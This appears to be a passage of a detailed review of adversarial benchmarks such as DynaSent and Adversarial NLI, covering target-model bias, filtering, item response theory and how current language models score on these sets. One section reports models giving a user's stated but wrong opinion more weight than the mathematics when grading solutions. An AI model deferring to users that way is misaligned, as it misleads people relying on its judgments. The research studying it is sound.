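DynaSent's design, in which the target scores at chance, reduces this problem but does not remove it. If the researchers add 50 random examples that A got right, A scores 33%, B 59%, C 67% and D 80%. The order is still wrong, but they can now correct for the selection. B is right on 40% of A's failures and 95.6% of A's successes. A's failures make up a tenth of the original examples, so B's accuracy on the original examples is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 95.6%, or 90%. Researchers could attempt the same correction for DynaSent, because the release includes the failed attempts and the target's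 predictions. The result would be accuracy on sentences that people wrote to fool Model 1, so Model 1 would still be at some disadvantage.

### Target bias in Adversarial NLI

The Adversarial NLI results show this kind of reversal. BERT was the target in round 1 and RoBERTa in rounds 2 and 3. XLNet, another pretrained model, was never a target. "All data" in the table means SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and all three adversarial rounds.

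| Accuracy (%) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI and MNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 91.3 | 86.7 |
| RoBERTa, SNLI and MNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 92.6 | 90.8 |
| BERT, all data | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 | 90.4 | 86.0 |
| XLNet, all data | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 | 91.8 | 89.6 |
| RoBERTa, all data | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 92.6 | 91.0 |

With the same training data, RoBERTa scores higher than BERT on SNLI and MNLI but lower on rounds 2 and 3. The models that writers were trying to fool did even worse. The round 2 target scored 19.3% on its own round, compared with 32.6% for a BERT model trained on the same data minus FEVER. In round 3 the corresponding scores were 20.4% and 33.4%. Both gaps are about 13 points, which is too large to be sampling error.

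Training on all three rounds removes most of this penalty, but the choice of target model still affects the comparison. RoBERTa leads BERT by 16.4 points on round 1, where BERT was the target, and by less than a point on rounds 2 and 3. RoBERTa beats XLNet on SNLI, MNLI and round 1 but trails it by 1.8 points on round 2 and 3.9 on round 3. The 1.8-point gap could easily be due to chance, because the test set has 1,000 examples.

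Nie and colleagues conclude that BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet have different weaknesses, possibly because their pretraining text differed. The paper compares the RoBERTa targets with BERT and XLNet models trained on all three rounds, which gives BERT and XLNet an advantage. Comparisons between models with similar training data are fairer and support the same conclusion.

Kiela and colleagues play the problem down, noting that scores on Adversarial NLI do not differ dramatically between models. That is fair for the models trained on all the data, which score within five points of each other on rounds 2 and 3, but a leaderboard ranks models by differences of that size.

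### What a low score means

Every model in the table that was trained only on SNLI and MNLI scored below 33% on rounds 2 and 3, which is worse than random guessing. Bowman (2021) argues in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that absolute scores on such sets are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities". If a model makes any errors, someone can collect them into a test set on which it scores zero, and similar models will also do badly.

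A careful human reader who disagrees with the majority label on some ambiguous sentences would also score zero on a test set made only of those sentences.

Bowman found papers that overlooked this, including one that used the Adversarial NLI results to claim that language models ignore negation. Those results can show that a model failed on particular sentences with negation, but not how often it fails on such sentences in general. Bowman treats the ranking of models on these sets as a largely separate question.

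### Bowman and Dahl's criteria

The ranking question is central to Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* They propose four criteria for a good benchmark:

1. **Validity.** A model that does well on the benchmark should be good at the task, for the kind of text the benchmark covers. The examples should include the full range of language and skills involved, and artefacts should not be enough to reach a near-human score.
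2. **Reliable labels.** The test set should not contain careless mistakes, and researchers need a way of handling examples on which people reasonably disagree.
3. **Statistical power.** The test set should be large and hard enough to detect any difference between models that matters.
4. **No reward for social bias.** A model with harmful biases should not score higher because of them.

Bowman and Dahl accept that ordinary benchmarks often fail these criteria, but argue that collecting examples that a model gets wrong is neither necessary nor sufficient to fix the benchmarks. They apply this argument to both adversarial filtering and writing examples against a model.

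Their main objection concerns validity. If the target model handles a skill well, examples of that skill rarely fool it, so the test set contains few of them even though the task requires the skill. In Kaushik and colleagues' study, for example, few of the questions that fooled BERT began with "when", so a new model that was bad at dates would lose little accuracy on a test set made of those questions.

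They also object that the leaderboard gives developers an incentive to build models that are "different without being better", like model D. They suggest, for example, that a developer could avoid using the target's pretraining text so that the new model shares fewer of the target's mistakes.

Hard examples help with statistical power. Bowman and Dahl estimate that a few thousand are enough to detect an improvement in accuracy from 80% to 81%. An improvement from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of errors, but they say that detecting it takes a hundred times as much data. The usual formula suggests a factor of only about 12, since the number of examples needed grows with *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*², where *p* is accuracy and *d* is the difference to detect. Even so, easy test sets become expensive as models improve. Bowman and Dahl put the cost of 500,000 new examples with ten labels each at over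 $1 million.

They would rather keep ordinary test sets and improve how people write and check them, such as by paying crowdworkers extra to avoid overused words. They also see a use for adversarial competitions that measure how hard it is to find valid failures in each of several systems. Such competitions treat the systems equally. If writers were assigned at random to A or B and their attempts resembled the original 1,000 examples, both models would have an error rate of 10%. Kaushik and colleagues randomly assigned writers to BERT and ELECTRA, although their aim was to compare training data.

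### Adding natural data

Kiela and colleagues agree that purely adversarial collection can produce unnatural data. They recommend combining adversarial examples with others, preferably natural ones, to measure both average and worst-case performance. This combination answers much of the objection about lost skills, because a model that had become worse at dates would make more mistakes on an ordinary sample of questions.

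However, scores on ordinary and adversarial tests have to stay separate. RoBERTa leads XLNet by 1.4 points on MNLI, an ordinary test, and trails it by 3.9 on round 3 of Adversarial NLI. Averaging the two scores puts XLNet ahead because the models are further apart on the adversarial test. Using ordinary test sets also reintroduces the artefacts that adversarial collection was meant to avoid.

Potts and colleagues used Model 0 to select the sentences in DynaSent's first round from real reviews, so the round is not a representative sample. A separate random sample of review sentences, labelled by the same readers, would be a better test of average performance.

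### Filtering with 18 different models

Human writers have targeted only a few models, so it is hard to measure how much the choice of target matters. Filtering an existing dataset is much cheaper than paying people to write new examples. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the filtering with 18 models on four tasks: SNLI, MNLI and two multiple-choice tests of common sense (Cosmos QA and SocialIQA).

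They adapted an algorithm called AFLite, which works as follows.

1. Researchers fine-tune the filtering model on a small part of the training data and use it to convert every example into a list of numbers.
2. They train many simple classifiers on these numbers, each with a different random part of the training examples.
3. They remove the evaluation examples that enough of the classifiers label correctly, along with the easiest training examples.
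4. They repeat the second and third steps until they find few easy examples left to remove.

The researchers fine-tuned each of the 18 models on the full training data, then tested it on the examples that remained after filtering. Stronger filtering models generally left test sets that were harder for all models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI evaluation set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model, a large version of DeBERTa. On the two common-sense tests, most models stayed well above chance.

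The rankings changed with the filtering model, even when the researchers ignored models that shared its pretraining. They say this may be because filtered sets are unreliable for comparing models, or because the remaining examples are so hard that models are close to guessing and small random differences decide their order.

The MNLI scores support the second explanation at least partly. The six strongest models were within 1.2 points of each other before filtering, so small changes in score could already reorder them. After the strongest filter, all 18 models scored between about 35% and 45%. On the common-sense tests, where the original scores were further apart, stronger models still tended to rank higher.

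Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, found a similar pattern in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models. To make a harder version, MMLU-Pro, its creators removed questions that more than half of eight models had answered correctly, then reviewed the rest. Li compared how 75 models ranked on the original questions that survived and on the full set. Of the 2,775 pairs of models, 261 changed order, compared with 16 to 39 for random subsets of the same size. Most of these changes involved a model that was close to guessing, which gives a score of 25%. Among the 35 models that scored at least 30% on the surviving questions, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, which is within the range for random subsets.

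Nearly every model fell in the ranking, often by several places, when Phang and colleagues filtered the test examples with the same pretrained model. None rose, and the weakest had no room to fall. Noise does not explain this pattern. The filtering model and the tested model were fine-tuned separately, so the drop must come largely from what they shared through pretraining.

Filtering also left a higher share of disputed examples. SNLI and MNLI include five people's labels for each evaluation example, and those people agreed less on the sets that stronger models had filtered. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. Validating the examples again after filtering, with a rule as strict as DynaSent's, would remove many of the ambiguous and mislabelled ones.

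### The smaller tests on human-written data

Phang and colleagues also tested their models on Adversarial NLI and on AdversarialQA, the question-answering data from *Beat the AI*. They had trained the models only on non-adversarial data, using SNLI and MNLI for inference and SQuAD for question answering.

About half of the models scored at chance on round 1 of Adversarial NLI, while the stronger ones did clearly better. On rounds 2 and 3, most models scored at chance, except the largest DeBERTa models, and RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance. On AdversarialQA, all the models generally scored lower when the questions were written against a stronger target model. These sets were harder for all the models, and there are signs that they were harder still for the target.

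Evidence for that penalty is limited because BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large were the only models both targeted and tested. The targets were also weaker than the models that disrupted the rankings most in the filtering experiments. The results do not show that human-written sets distort rankings as much as filtered ones. Phang and colleagues recommend using a wide range of models and not judging a test set's difficulty by the target's score.

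### Using more than one target

Kiela and colleagues propose using a varied ensemble of models to counter target bias. In the example with A and B, suppose half of the test set comes from A's failures and half from B's. Each model gets 0% on the half built from its own failures and 40% on the other, so both score 20% and the comparison between them is fair. But a third model with the same overall accuracy, which shares 60 failures with each, scores 40%.

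With *n* equally accurate targets that overlap in this way, each trails an outside model by 40/*n* points, which is 20 points with two targets and 4 with ten. A larger ensemble therefore narrows the gap a lot, but the gap would still be large with the two architectures in Dynabench's fourth NLI round.

Li measured this penalty with panels of models that vote on which items to keep. Suppose a benchmark keeps a question only if fewer than two of four models, including model A, answer it correctly. If exactly one of the other three succeeds, the benchmark keeps the question only if A fails. A's vote can therefore lower A's score on the final set but never raise it, compared with giving A's place to an outside model.

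On BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the penalty for voting fell from 4.07 points with eight models on the panel to 0.39 with 96. This is close to the pattern in the example, where doubling the number of targets halves the gap. On MMLU the penalty fell more slowly, from 6.48 points with eight models to 1.03 with 64.

Models that didn't vote can also be disadvantaged if they are related to models that did. In another BigCodeBench experiment, Li gave four of the eight places on the panel to models from one family. Other members of that family scored 0.66 points lower, relative to similar models, than when the panel was more varied. In MMLU-Pro, Llama 2 models and their descendants held four of the eight votes. Li found 36 pairs of models whose order clearly reversed on the surviving questions, and in every pair the model that lost its lead was a descendant of Llama 2. The later review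 of the questions may have contributed to these reversals.

These panels filtered existing questions, whereas writers on Dynabench see a model's predictions and change their examples in response, so the penalty could be larger there. The 13-point gaps in Adversarial NLI suggest that it can be larger, at least with one architecture. Varied ensembles are a good way to reduce target bias, but rankings should still list the targets and their close relatives separately, as Li recommends.

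Kiela and colleagues concede that even a varied ensemble may not represent future models. Newer models may find cues that every member missed. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a legal multiple-choice test set that researchers had filtered until one model could no longer pick the answers from the options alone. GPT-5.6 could still answer 51.5% of the questions correctly that way. Because the filter used only one model, the result does not show how well a varied ensemble would have worked.

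### Comparing scores across rounds

Kiela and colleagues recommend testing on every past round, which would show whether new models have lost abilities that earlier ones had. They suggest that recent rounds might be given more weight, but the choice of weights can change the order of models with similar scores.

| Average over the three Adversarial NLI rounds (%) | RoBERTa, all data | XLNet, all data |
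|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| Weighted by number of examples | 55.0 | 55.1 |
| Weights of 1, 2 and 3, favouring recent rounds | 50.8 | 52.3 |

(Nie and colleagues give an overall score of 53.7% for RoBERTa, which does not match their own scores for the three rounds.)

Giving more weight to the two recent rounds favours XLNet because both targeted RoBERTa. Past rounds balance out this bias only if different rounds target different kinds of model.

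A benchmark that keeps changing also makes new results harder to compare with old ones. Kiela and colleagues point to WMT, a yearly machine translation competition, where researchers accept that scores on the 2014 and 2016 test sets are not comparable and have coped. WMT is a good precedent for replacing test sets, but its organisers took their test sentences in those years from news articles, without choosing ones that a particular system had translated badly. Systems could therefore compete fairly within a year. The comparison may not be fair when the test set was written against one of the systems.

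Dynabench's plan for live evaluation better addresses the problem of changing tests. If developers upload their models, the platform can run old models on new rounds and new models on old ones, so every comparison uses the same examples. But using the same examples would not correct for how they were chosen.

### Measuring difficulty against human answers

A test set can be very hard without being useful for comparing models. Vania, Htut and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*, examined 29 test sets with a method from educational testing. Item response theory estimates a skill for each test-taker and a difficulty for each question from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In its simpler form, the probability of a correct answer is

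*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*s* − *d*))),

where *s* is the test-taker's skill, *d* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is its discrimination, which measures how sharply the probability rises with skill. Vania and colleagues added a term for lucky guesses. They used answers from 18 models, each at five stages of training, and measured how steep each question's curve was at the skill of the best model. If a question is far too hard or far too easy, the curve is nearly flat there, and a slightly better model gains almost nothing.

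Adversarial NLI had many difficult examples, but Quoref, HellaSwag and MC-TACO were the best test sets for separating strong models. HellaSwag's creators used adversarial filtering, so a test set can still be useful for separating strong models when a model was used to select its examples. Across the 22 sets with human scores, the gap between people and RoBERTa correlated only weakly (0.21) with how well a set separated strong models.

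Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, added human answers to this approach. Their measure, AdvScore, is high when people are more likely than models to answer correctly, experts perform consistently, and the question separates test-takers of different skill:

AdvScore = *m* / (1 + *δ*) × (1 + *κ*).

The margin *m* is the predicted probability that skilled people answer correctly minus the predicted probability that skilled models do. "Skilled" means above average for their own group. *δ* measures how much the predicted probabilities vary among the most skilled people, as a sign of ambiguity. *κ* equals 1 − e^(−*a*), so it rises from 0 towards 1 as discrimination *a* increases.

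If a question has a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination of 2, skilled people with an average skill of 1 have a 73% chance of answering correctly, and skilled models with an average skill of 0 have a 27% chance. The margin is therefore 0.46. With *δ* at 0.08 and *κ* at 0.86, AdvScore is about 0.80.

Sung and colleagues used answers from people and ten models to calculate the average score for four datasets. They also collected one of these, AdvQA, by having trivia writers compose questions against live models. Editors and players then removed poor questions, leaving 182.

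| Dataset | Margin *m* | Expert variation *δ* | Separation *κ* | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA (trivia) | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe (trivia) | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| FM2 (fact-checking) | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle (two-step questions) | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 | −0.21 |

A negative score means the skilled models did better than the skilled people. FM2 and Bamboogle have had negative scores since 2022, although their creators meant them to be adversarial. TrickMe had the highest score with the models of 2020, but its score then fell sharply. AdvQA's score fell least. The comparison favours AdvQA because its writers worked against newer models in 2023, while TrickMe dates from 2019.

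AdvScore can reveal that a test set is hard only for the model it was written against, because other models will do well on it and the margin between people and models will shrink. But it is much less informative about individual questions. It places people and models on a single skill scale, so the group with the higher average skill will have the higher predicted probability of answering correctly on every question with positive discrimination. One Bamboogle question asks for the founding date of the university where plutonium was discovered. About 45% of people and 17% of models answered correctly, yet its AdvScore is −0.365. Sung and colleagues present such cases as evidence that raw success rates mislead, but the same cases could equally show that a single scale is too simple when people and models find different questions hard.

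The penalty for ambiguity is also small. One AdvQA question asks for the colour of the sky in a painting whose sky has several colours. Sung and colleagues attribute the question's fairly low score to expert disagreement, but its *δ* of 0.106 reduces the score by less than 10%.

AdvScore does not correct the comparison between A and B either. If researchers estimate A's skill from questions they kept because A got them wrong, the estimate will be too low. They would need to estimate both models' skill from questions that neither model helped to select.

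## How current language models do on these sets

Current language models can attempt sentiment analysis and inference from written instructions alone (zero-shot prompting) or from instructions and some solved examples (few-shot prompting). The target models of 2019 and 2020 could do neither, so some of the difficulty that writers built into these datasets may not apply to current models.

### DynaSent

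The newest published DynaSent scores appear to be in Beno's *ELECTRA and GPT-4o* (2025). They come from two OpenAI models released in 2024, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, so they don't measure the best models of late 2026. For the zero-shot scores, Beno asked each model for one word, "negative", "neutral" or "positive". Beno also fine-tuned both models, and the older ELECTRA, on 93,553 DynaSent sentences and 8,544 film-review sentences from SST.

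| Macro F1 on the test sets | Round 1 | Round 2 | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-Large, fine-tuned | 86.2 | 77.3 | 71.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, zero-shot | 81.2 | 77.0 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 81.0 | 80.1 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 89.6 | 87.1 | 75.7 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 90.6 | 89.0 | 74.0 |
| Estimate for one human reader | 88.0 | 90.0 | |

Potts and colleagues proposed starting a new round once a model reached the human estimate. The fine-tuned GPT-4o scores above that estimate on round 1 and one point below it on round 2, where the margin of error is more than two points. By their rule, a 2024 model solved the first round and more or less solved the second, so people would next write a third round against it. No third round seems to have appeared. Dynabench has moved from Meta to MLCommons, an industry consortium, which used it in 2023 for a contest to find prompts that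 make image generators produce harmful pictures.

Round 2 is also hard mainly for models like the one its writers tried to fool. ELECTRA-Large scored nine points lower on round 2 than on round 1, while GPT-4o, fine-tuned on the same sentences, dropped less than two points. The writers' target, Model 1, was a RoBERTa model, and ELECTRA is much closer to RoBERTa in size and design than GPT-4o is.

Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o did no better on round 1 than Model 1, which scored 81.4 in 2020. GPT-4o probably understood review sentences better than a small model four years older, but the prompt it was given did not define "neutral". DynaSent's readers had a written definition, and Model 1 was trained on thousands of their decisions. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4o's score by about nine points on each DynaSent round but by only two on SST. Much of the gain on DynaSent probably came from learning how its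 readers separate neutral from the other labels, although SST may also have gained less because it made up just 8% of the training data.

Another of Beno's experiments supports the same conclusion. ELECTRA-Base, a small model fine-tuned on the same data, scored 82.1 on round 1, and GPT-4o-mini scored 81.2 without fine-tuning. Adding ELECTRA's prediction to GPT-4o-mini's prompt raised GPT-4o-mini's score to 86.4. ELECTRA had learned how these readers label, and GPT-4o-mini was presumably better at interpreting the text, so combining them could correct some of each model's mistakes. On round 2, where ELECTRA-Base scored only 70.7, adding its predictions lowered GPT-4o-mini's score from 77.0 to 75.3.

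### Adversarial NLI

Adversarial NLI has much newer results. In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight language models with a short prompt that asked for a one-word answer. They switched reasoning off for every model except Grok 4.7, which always reasons before it answers. They tested Grok 4.7 on only the first 400 examples of each task. The table includes seven of the eight models, with fine-tuned RoBERTa models for comparison.

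| Accuracy (%) | MNLI | Adversarial NLI, average of three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned for each benchmark | 87.8 | 56.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 51.4 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 61.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 57.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 63.6 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 75.2 |
| Grok 4.7, with reasoning | 71.8 | 77.9 |

The best average is about 78%, 22 points above RoBERTa, which was trained on the Adversarial NLI data. Nie and colleagues' human validators agreed with the writer's label about 85% of the time, though the selection of examples slightly inflated this figure.

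The paper breaks down the language models' scores by round only for OLMo 3, a family of open models whose pretraining text is public.

| Accuracy (%) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on Adversarial NLI | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B, zero-shot | 63.0 | 50.1 | 47.5 |
| OLMo 3 32B, zero-shot | 74.0 | 61.1 | 56.8 |
| OLMo 3 32B, five examples | 75.0 | 64.4 | 60.8 |

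(The OLMo figures include a correction for models that favour one answer. It subtracts each answer's average score over the whole test set before choosing the highest.)

OLMo 3 32B matches RoBERTa on round 1, which was built to fool BERT, and beats it by 12 points on rounds 2 and 3, which were built to fool RoBERTa models. OLMo still finds the later rounds harder than the first, so RoBERTa's particular weaknesses are not the only reason they are hard.

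*The ROI of Small Examples* (Perez, Gabín and Parapar, 2026) reports macro F1 on round 3 alone for six open models with up to about 30 billion parameters. Google's Gemma 3 27B had the highest score, 66.8, with 24 solved examples in the prompt; it scored 60.0 without any. Adding examples raised the other five models' scores by two to six points. These are the best results among several prompt lengths, so they slightly overstate performance.

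The choice of prompt and scoring can matter as much as the choice of model. In Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 52% of the MNLI examples, although no label is correct for much more than a third of them. These numbers are best read as a model's performance with one short instruction, since a longer prompt or permission to reason might raise DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score a good deal.

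### Exposure to the test sets

Both datasets have been public for about six years, so a model may have seen the test examples during training. A high score could also reflect better understanding or familiarity with how the annotators label.

Anyone can search OLMo's training text. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took exact runs of 13 words from each example and searched for them in the pretraining text of OLMo 2, because an index for OLMo 3 was not yet available. They found most of the premises from rounds 1 and 2, as expected for Wikipedia passages, but only 18 (2.5%) of the 719 hypotheses with at least 13 words. If the training text had included the benchmark, it would have included the hypotheses too, so memorised test items probably explain little of OLMo's gains over RoBERTa. The search would miss paraphrased or reformatted copies, and it covered only part of each text.

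When a model's training data is private, researchers have to rely on indirect signs of memorisation, which are easy to misread. In one test, researchers hid a word from each example and asked Qwen3.8-27B to fill it in. The model recovered the exact word in 67.5% of round 1 examples, but it could often copy the word from the other sentence of the pair. When the researchers hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the example, the rate fell to 34.0%, not far from the 29.0% for MNLI.

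They also checked whether models handled damaged examples better, such as those with all the nouns missing, when the premise was familiar. Of 80 comparisons across four open models, only seven showed a reliable difference, and these went in both directions. This is evidence against memorisation as the reason models can handle damaged sentences, though exposure may still have raised their scores on intact ones.

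New examples written after a model's training test more directly whether its score depends on having seen the items. The researchers built 168 MNLI-style and 148 cue-free examples from recent Wikipedia sentences, and all eight models scored at least 93% on both kinds. Ordinary inference of this kind therefore does not depend on having seen the items. But the new examples are much easier than Adversarial NLI, and nobody tried to fool a model with them. Measuring how much exposure contributes to a score of 78% would require a new set as hard as Adversarial NLI, written by people trying to fool a current model.

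DynaSent has had no comparable check. Its round 1 sentences come from a public collection of Yelp reviews, so many models have probably been trained on the text, with or without the labels.

### Learning how the annotators label

OLMo 3 7B scores 17 points higher than Grok 4.7 on MNLI but 26 points lower on Adversarial NLI. Both scored 98.2% on the new MNLI-style examples, so Grok can evidently do the kind of inference that MNLI asks for. The researchers kept only those new examples on which human raters agreed with the intended label, while MNLI contains many pairs that a careful reader could label differently. The most likely reason for Grok's low MNLI score is that its answers on such pairs often differ from the annotators' labels. A RoBERTa model trained on 393,000 MNLI labels, by contrast, learns which labels annotators usually choose for them.

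Question answering has a simpler version of this problem. Perez and colleagues also tested their six models on the *Beat the AI* questions, where adding examples to the prompt raised the word-overlap score (F1) by 11 to 24 points. Microsoft's Phi-4 went from 42.4 to 66.0 with 51 examples. It is very unlikely to have learned to read better from 51 questions, but the examples show how short an answer should be, and F1 penalises long answers. If the reference answer is "gravity" and a model replies "Precipitation falls because of gravity", the reply is correct but scores only 0.33 because just one of its five words matches. Consistent with this explanation, all six models did best when the researchers filled the prompt with many short examples instead of a few long ones.

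It makes sense for a company to fine-tune a model on DynaSent if it wants reviews labelled by DynaSent's definition of neutral. But a nine-point gain from fine-tuning should not all be counted as better understanding, since some of it may come from fitting the annotators' judgments.

### How disagreement limits the score

When readers disagree about a sentence, its label depends partly on who read it. Suppose 60% of all readers would call a sentence neutral and 40% would call it positive. A majority of five randomly chosen readers would call it neutral 68% of the time. A model that always gives the more common reading would be marked wrong the other 32% of the time, and no improvement to the model could lower that error rate.

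DynaSent's rule that four of five readers must agree excludes most sentences like this one. Among those that get through, the label matches the more common reading 79% of the time, or 99% if readers split 80 to 20. The accuracy limit on DynaSent's test sets is therefore probably well above 90%, and a good model can score higher than a single reader does.

The effect is visible in ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with 100 labels each. Its creators chose pairs on which the original five annotators had split. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) reports how often 13 models, all answering without reasoning first, gave the most common label on the MNLI part of the collection.

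| Accuracy (%) by reader agreement | All pairs | At least 70% agree | At least 80% agree | At least 90% agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.3 | 88.3 | 92.4 | 98.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 75.1 | 91.2 | 94.5 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 43.0 | 52.1 | 59.2 | 70.2 |

GPT-5.6 Sol seems to fail on more than a quarter of all the pairs, but it makes almost no mistakes on those where nearly all readers agree. The last column is imprecise because its percentages are consistent with a group of only 57 pairs, where one mistake lowers the score by nearly two percentage points. People also agree more on easy sentences, so the columns differ in difficulty as well as label quality. The smallest model's results show this, since it still gets 30% of the clearest pairs wrong.

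Disagreement probably explains less of the shortfall on Adversarial NLI. The linguist who examined its development sets found only 3% to 4% of examples ambiguous or debatable. Even if the true share is twice that, a model with 78% accuracy is making many real mistakes. Breaking down current models' errors by validator agreement would settle the question, and Nie and colleagues' validation produced the votes needed to do so.

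### Do current models still use shortcuts?

Hiding the premise is one way to look for shortcuts. The next table gives the share of each model's lead over chance that remained when Talman and Chatzikyriakidis showed it only the hypothesis.

| Lead over chance kept without the premise (%) | MNLI | Adversarial NLI |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 | 15 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 39 | 30 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32 | 24 |
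| Muse Glimmer 30B | 17 | 32 |
| GPT-4o | 26 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29 | 33 |

Three of the six models kept more on Adversarial NLI than on MNLI, even though the Adversarial NLI writers were supposed to defeat such cues. Some cues survived, since in rounds 2 and 3 most models lost 8 to 14 points less on the examples that a simple classifier could solve from the hypothesis alone than on the rest.

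But current models also know a great deal, and the premises in the first two rounds come from Wikipedia. If a hypothesis gives the wrong birthplace for a well-known person, a model can reject it without reading the passage. The researchers measured the effect of such knowledge on BioASQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about biomedical research. Without the evidence passages, five models kept 64% to 89% of their lead over chance, although a classifier trained on the wording of the questions did no better than always giving the more common answer. A large model's good score on a partial input is therefore no longer clear evidence of an annotation artefact.

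The new MNLI-style examples give better evidence that models still use the cues. When the researchers removed all the nouns, all eight models lost less accuracy on examples whose label a hypothesis-only classifier could guess than on the rest. The difference ranged from 11 to 28 points and was statistically reliable for seven of the eight, including GPT-4o and Grok 4.7. Even a reasoning model evidently relies on the old cues when the sentences no longer make sense. On intact sentences without those cues, the same models were right at least 93% of the time, so they do not need the cues for examples this easy.

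### Changing the cue and asking again

Researchers who know what the cue is can change it and see whether the answer changes. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, did this with six open models of 1.5 to 12 billion parameters from the Gemma 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 families. In one task, a model judged whether the solution to a maths problem was correct. The researchers added a sentence in which the user thought the solution was correct, thought it was incorrect or was unsure, and designed the test so that this opinion was usually wrong.

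The metric is AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen correct solution a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5. Without fine-tuning, the models averaged 0.113, so they scored the incorrect solution higher almost nine times out of ten. They were responding to the user's opinion far more than to the mathematics.

To remove the effect, the researchers made a copy of each input for every possible value of the cue and averaged the model's predictions:

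f(x) = Σ *w*ₛ M(x with the cue set to *s*),

where M is the model's predicted probability and the weights *w*ₛ add up to 1. Suppose a model would give one solution a 60% chance of being correct if it ignored the user, and another a 40% chance. An encouraging opinion adds 2 to the log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and a discouraging one subtracts 2.

| | Without the cue | User says correct | User says incorrect | Average |
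|---|---|---|---|---|
| First solution | 60% | 92% | 17% | 54% |
| Second solution | 40% | 83% | 8% | 46% |

If the user doubts the first solution and praises the second, the model gives them 17% and 83%, which is the wrong order. The averages are in the right order but closer to 50% than they should be. Matton and colleagues prove that any fixed weights preserve the correct order if the cue shifts the log-odds by the same amount in every example.

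With equal weights, AUROC on the maths task rose from 0.113 to 0.609. Deleting the opinion gave a similar 0.619. The models were therefore weak at grading maths even without the misleading opinions, which pushed their performance far below chance. In a second task, models had to tell attorneys from paralegals by their biographies, with gender as the cue. AUROC rose only from 0.762 to 0.792 without fine-tuning. It rose much more, from 0.271 to 0.913, for models that the researchers had first fine-tuned on data with a strong link between gender and occupation.

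The method needs no retraining, but someone has to know the cue and all its values in advance. Adversarial writing could reveal them. For example, after DynaSent's writers found that "They said it would be great" misled Model 1, researchers could test any later model by changing who holds the opinion. None of the six models was close to the most capable models in 2026, so the results are weak evidence of how strongly the best models defer to a user.

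### When the words mislead

For a newer test of sentiment analysis, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder?*, collected 620 video clips in which a speaker's words misleadingly suggest one sentiment while the voice or face shows the opposite. In one clip, a speaker says sarcastically that "there's no place I would rather be than here". The task is to decide whether the speaker's sentiment is positive or negative.

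The models given video or audio of the clips were all open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They got at most 32.7% right, while guessing would give 50%. On 280 other clips, where the words pointed to the right answer and the face or gestures were misleading, all the models scored at least 89.6%.

The low scores are largely due to how the researchers chose the clips. They kept a clip only if most of a panel of four text-only language models misread its transcript, and if at least two of three human annotators were misled by the transcript but not by the full clip. A model that interprets the transcripts as the panel did will score close to zero, for the same reason that BERT scores zero on round 1 of Adversarial NLI. Wang and colleagues point out that reversing every answer of a text-only model would give 94.4% on these clips without any sound or picture. Reversing the answers gives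 only 0.7% on the other 280 clips, which is why they report both sets.

The paired comparison is more convincing because it tested three models on the same silent clips, first without a transcript and then with one. Adding the transcript lowered accuracy by 46 to 53 points, so the models had identified the right sentiment from the picture and then switched to the one the words suggested. The clips were chosen to be misleading, so this result shows how the models resolve conflicts between words and picture, but not how often such conflicts arise in ordinary video.

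Larger commercial models have had fewer direct tests of this kind. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found in *Brittlebench* that the most harmful typos and similar changes to words lowered the scores of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by an average of 9.3 and 6.5 points, respectively. These drops measure sensitivity to noise rather than reliance on a cue.

### Keeping only the questions that models fail

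Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes AI as progressing faster than the evaluations meant to measure it. One response is to build benchmarks only from questions that the best available models get wrong. The best-known example is Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in January 2025. It has 2,500 questions written by specialists in many academic fields.

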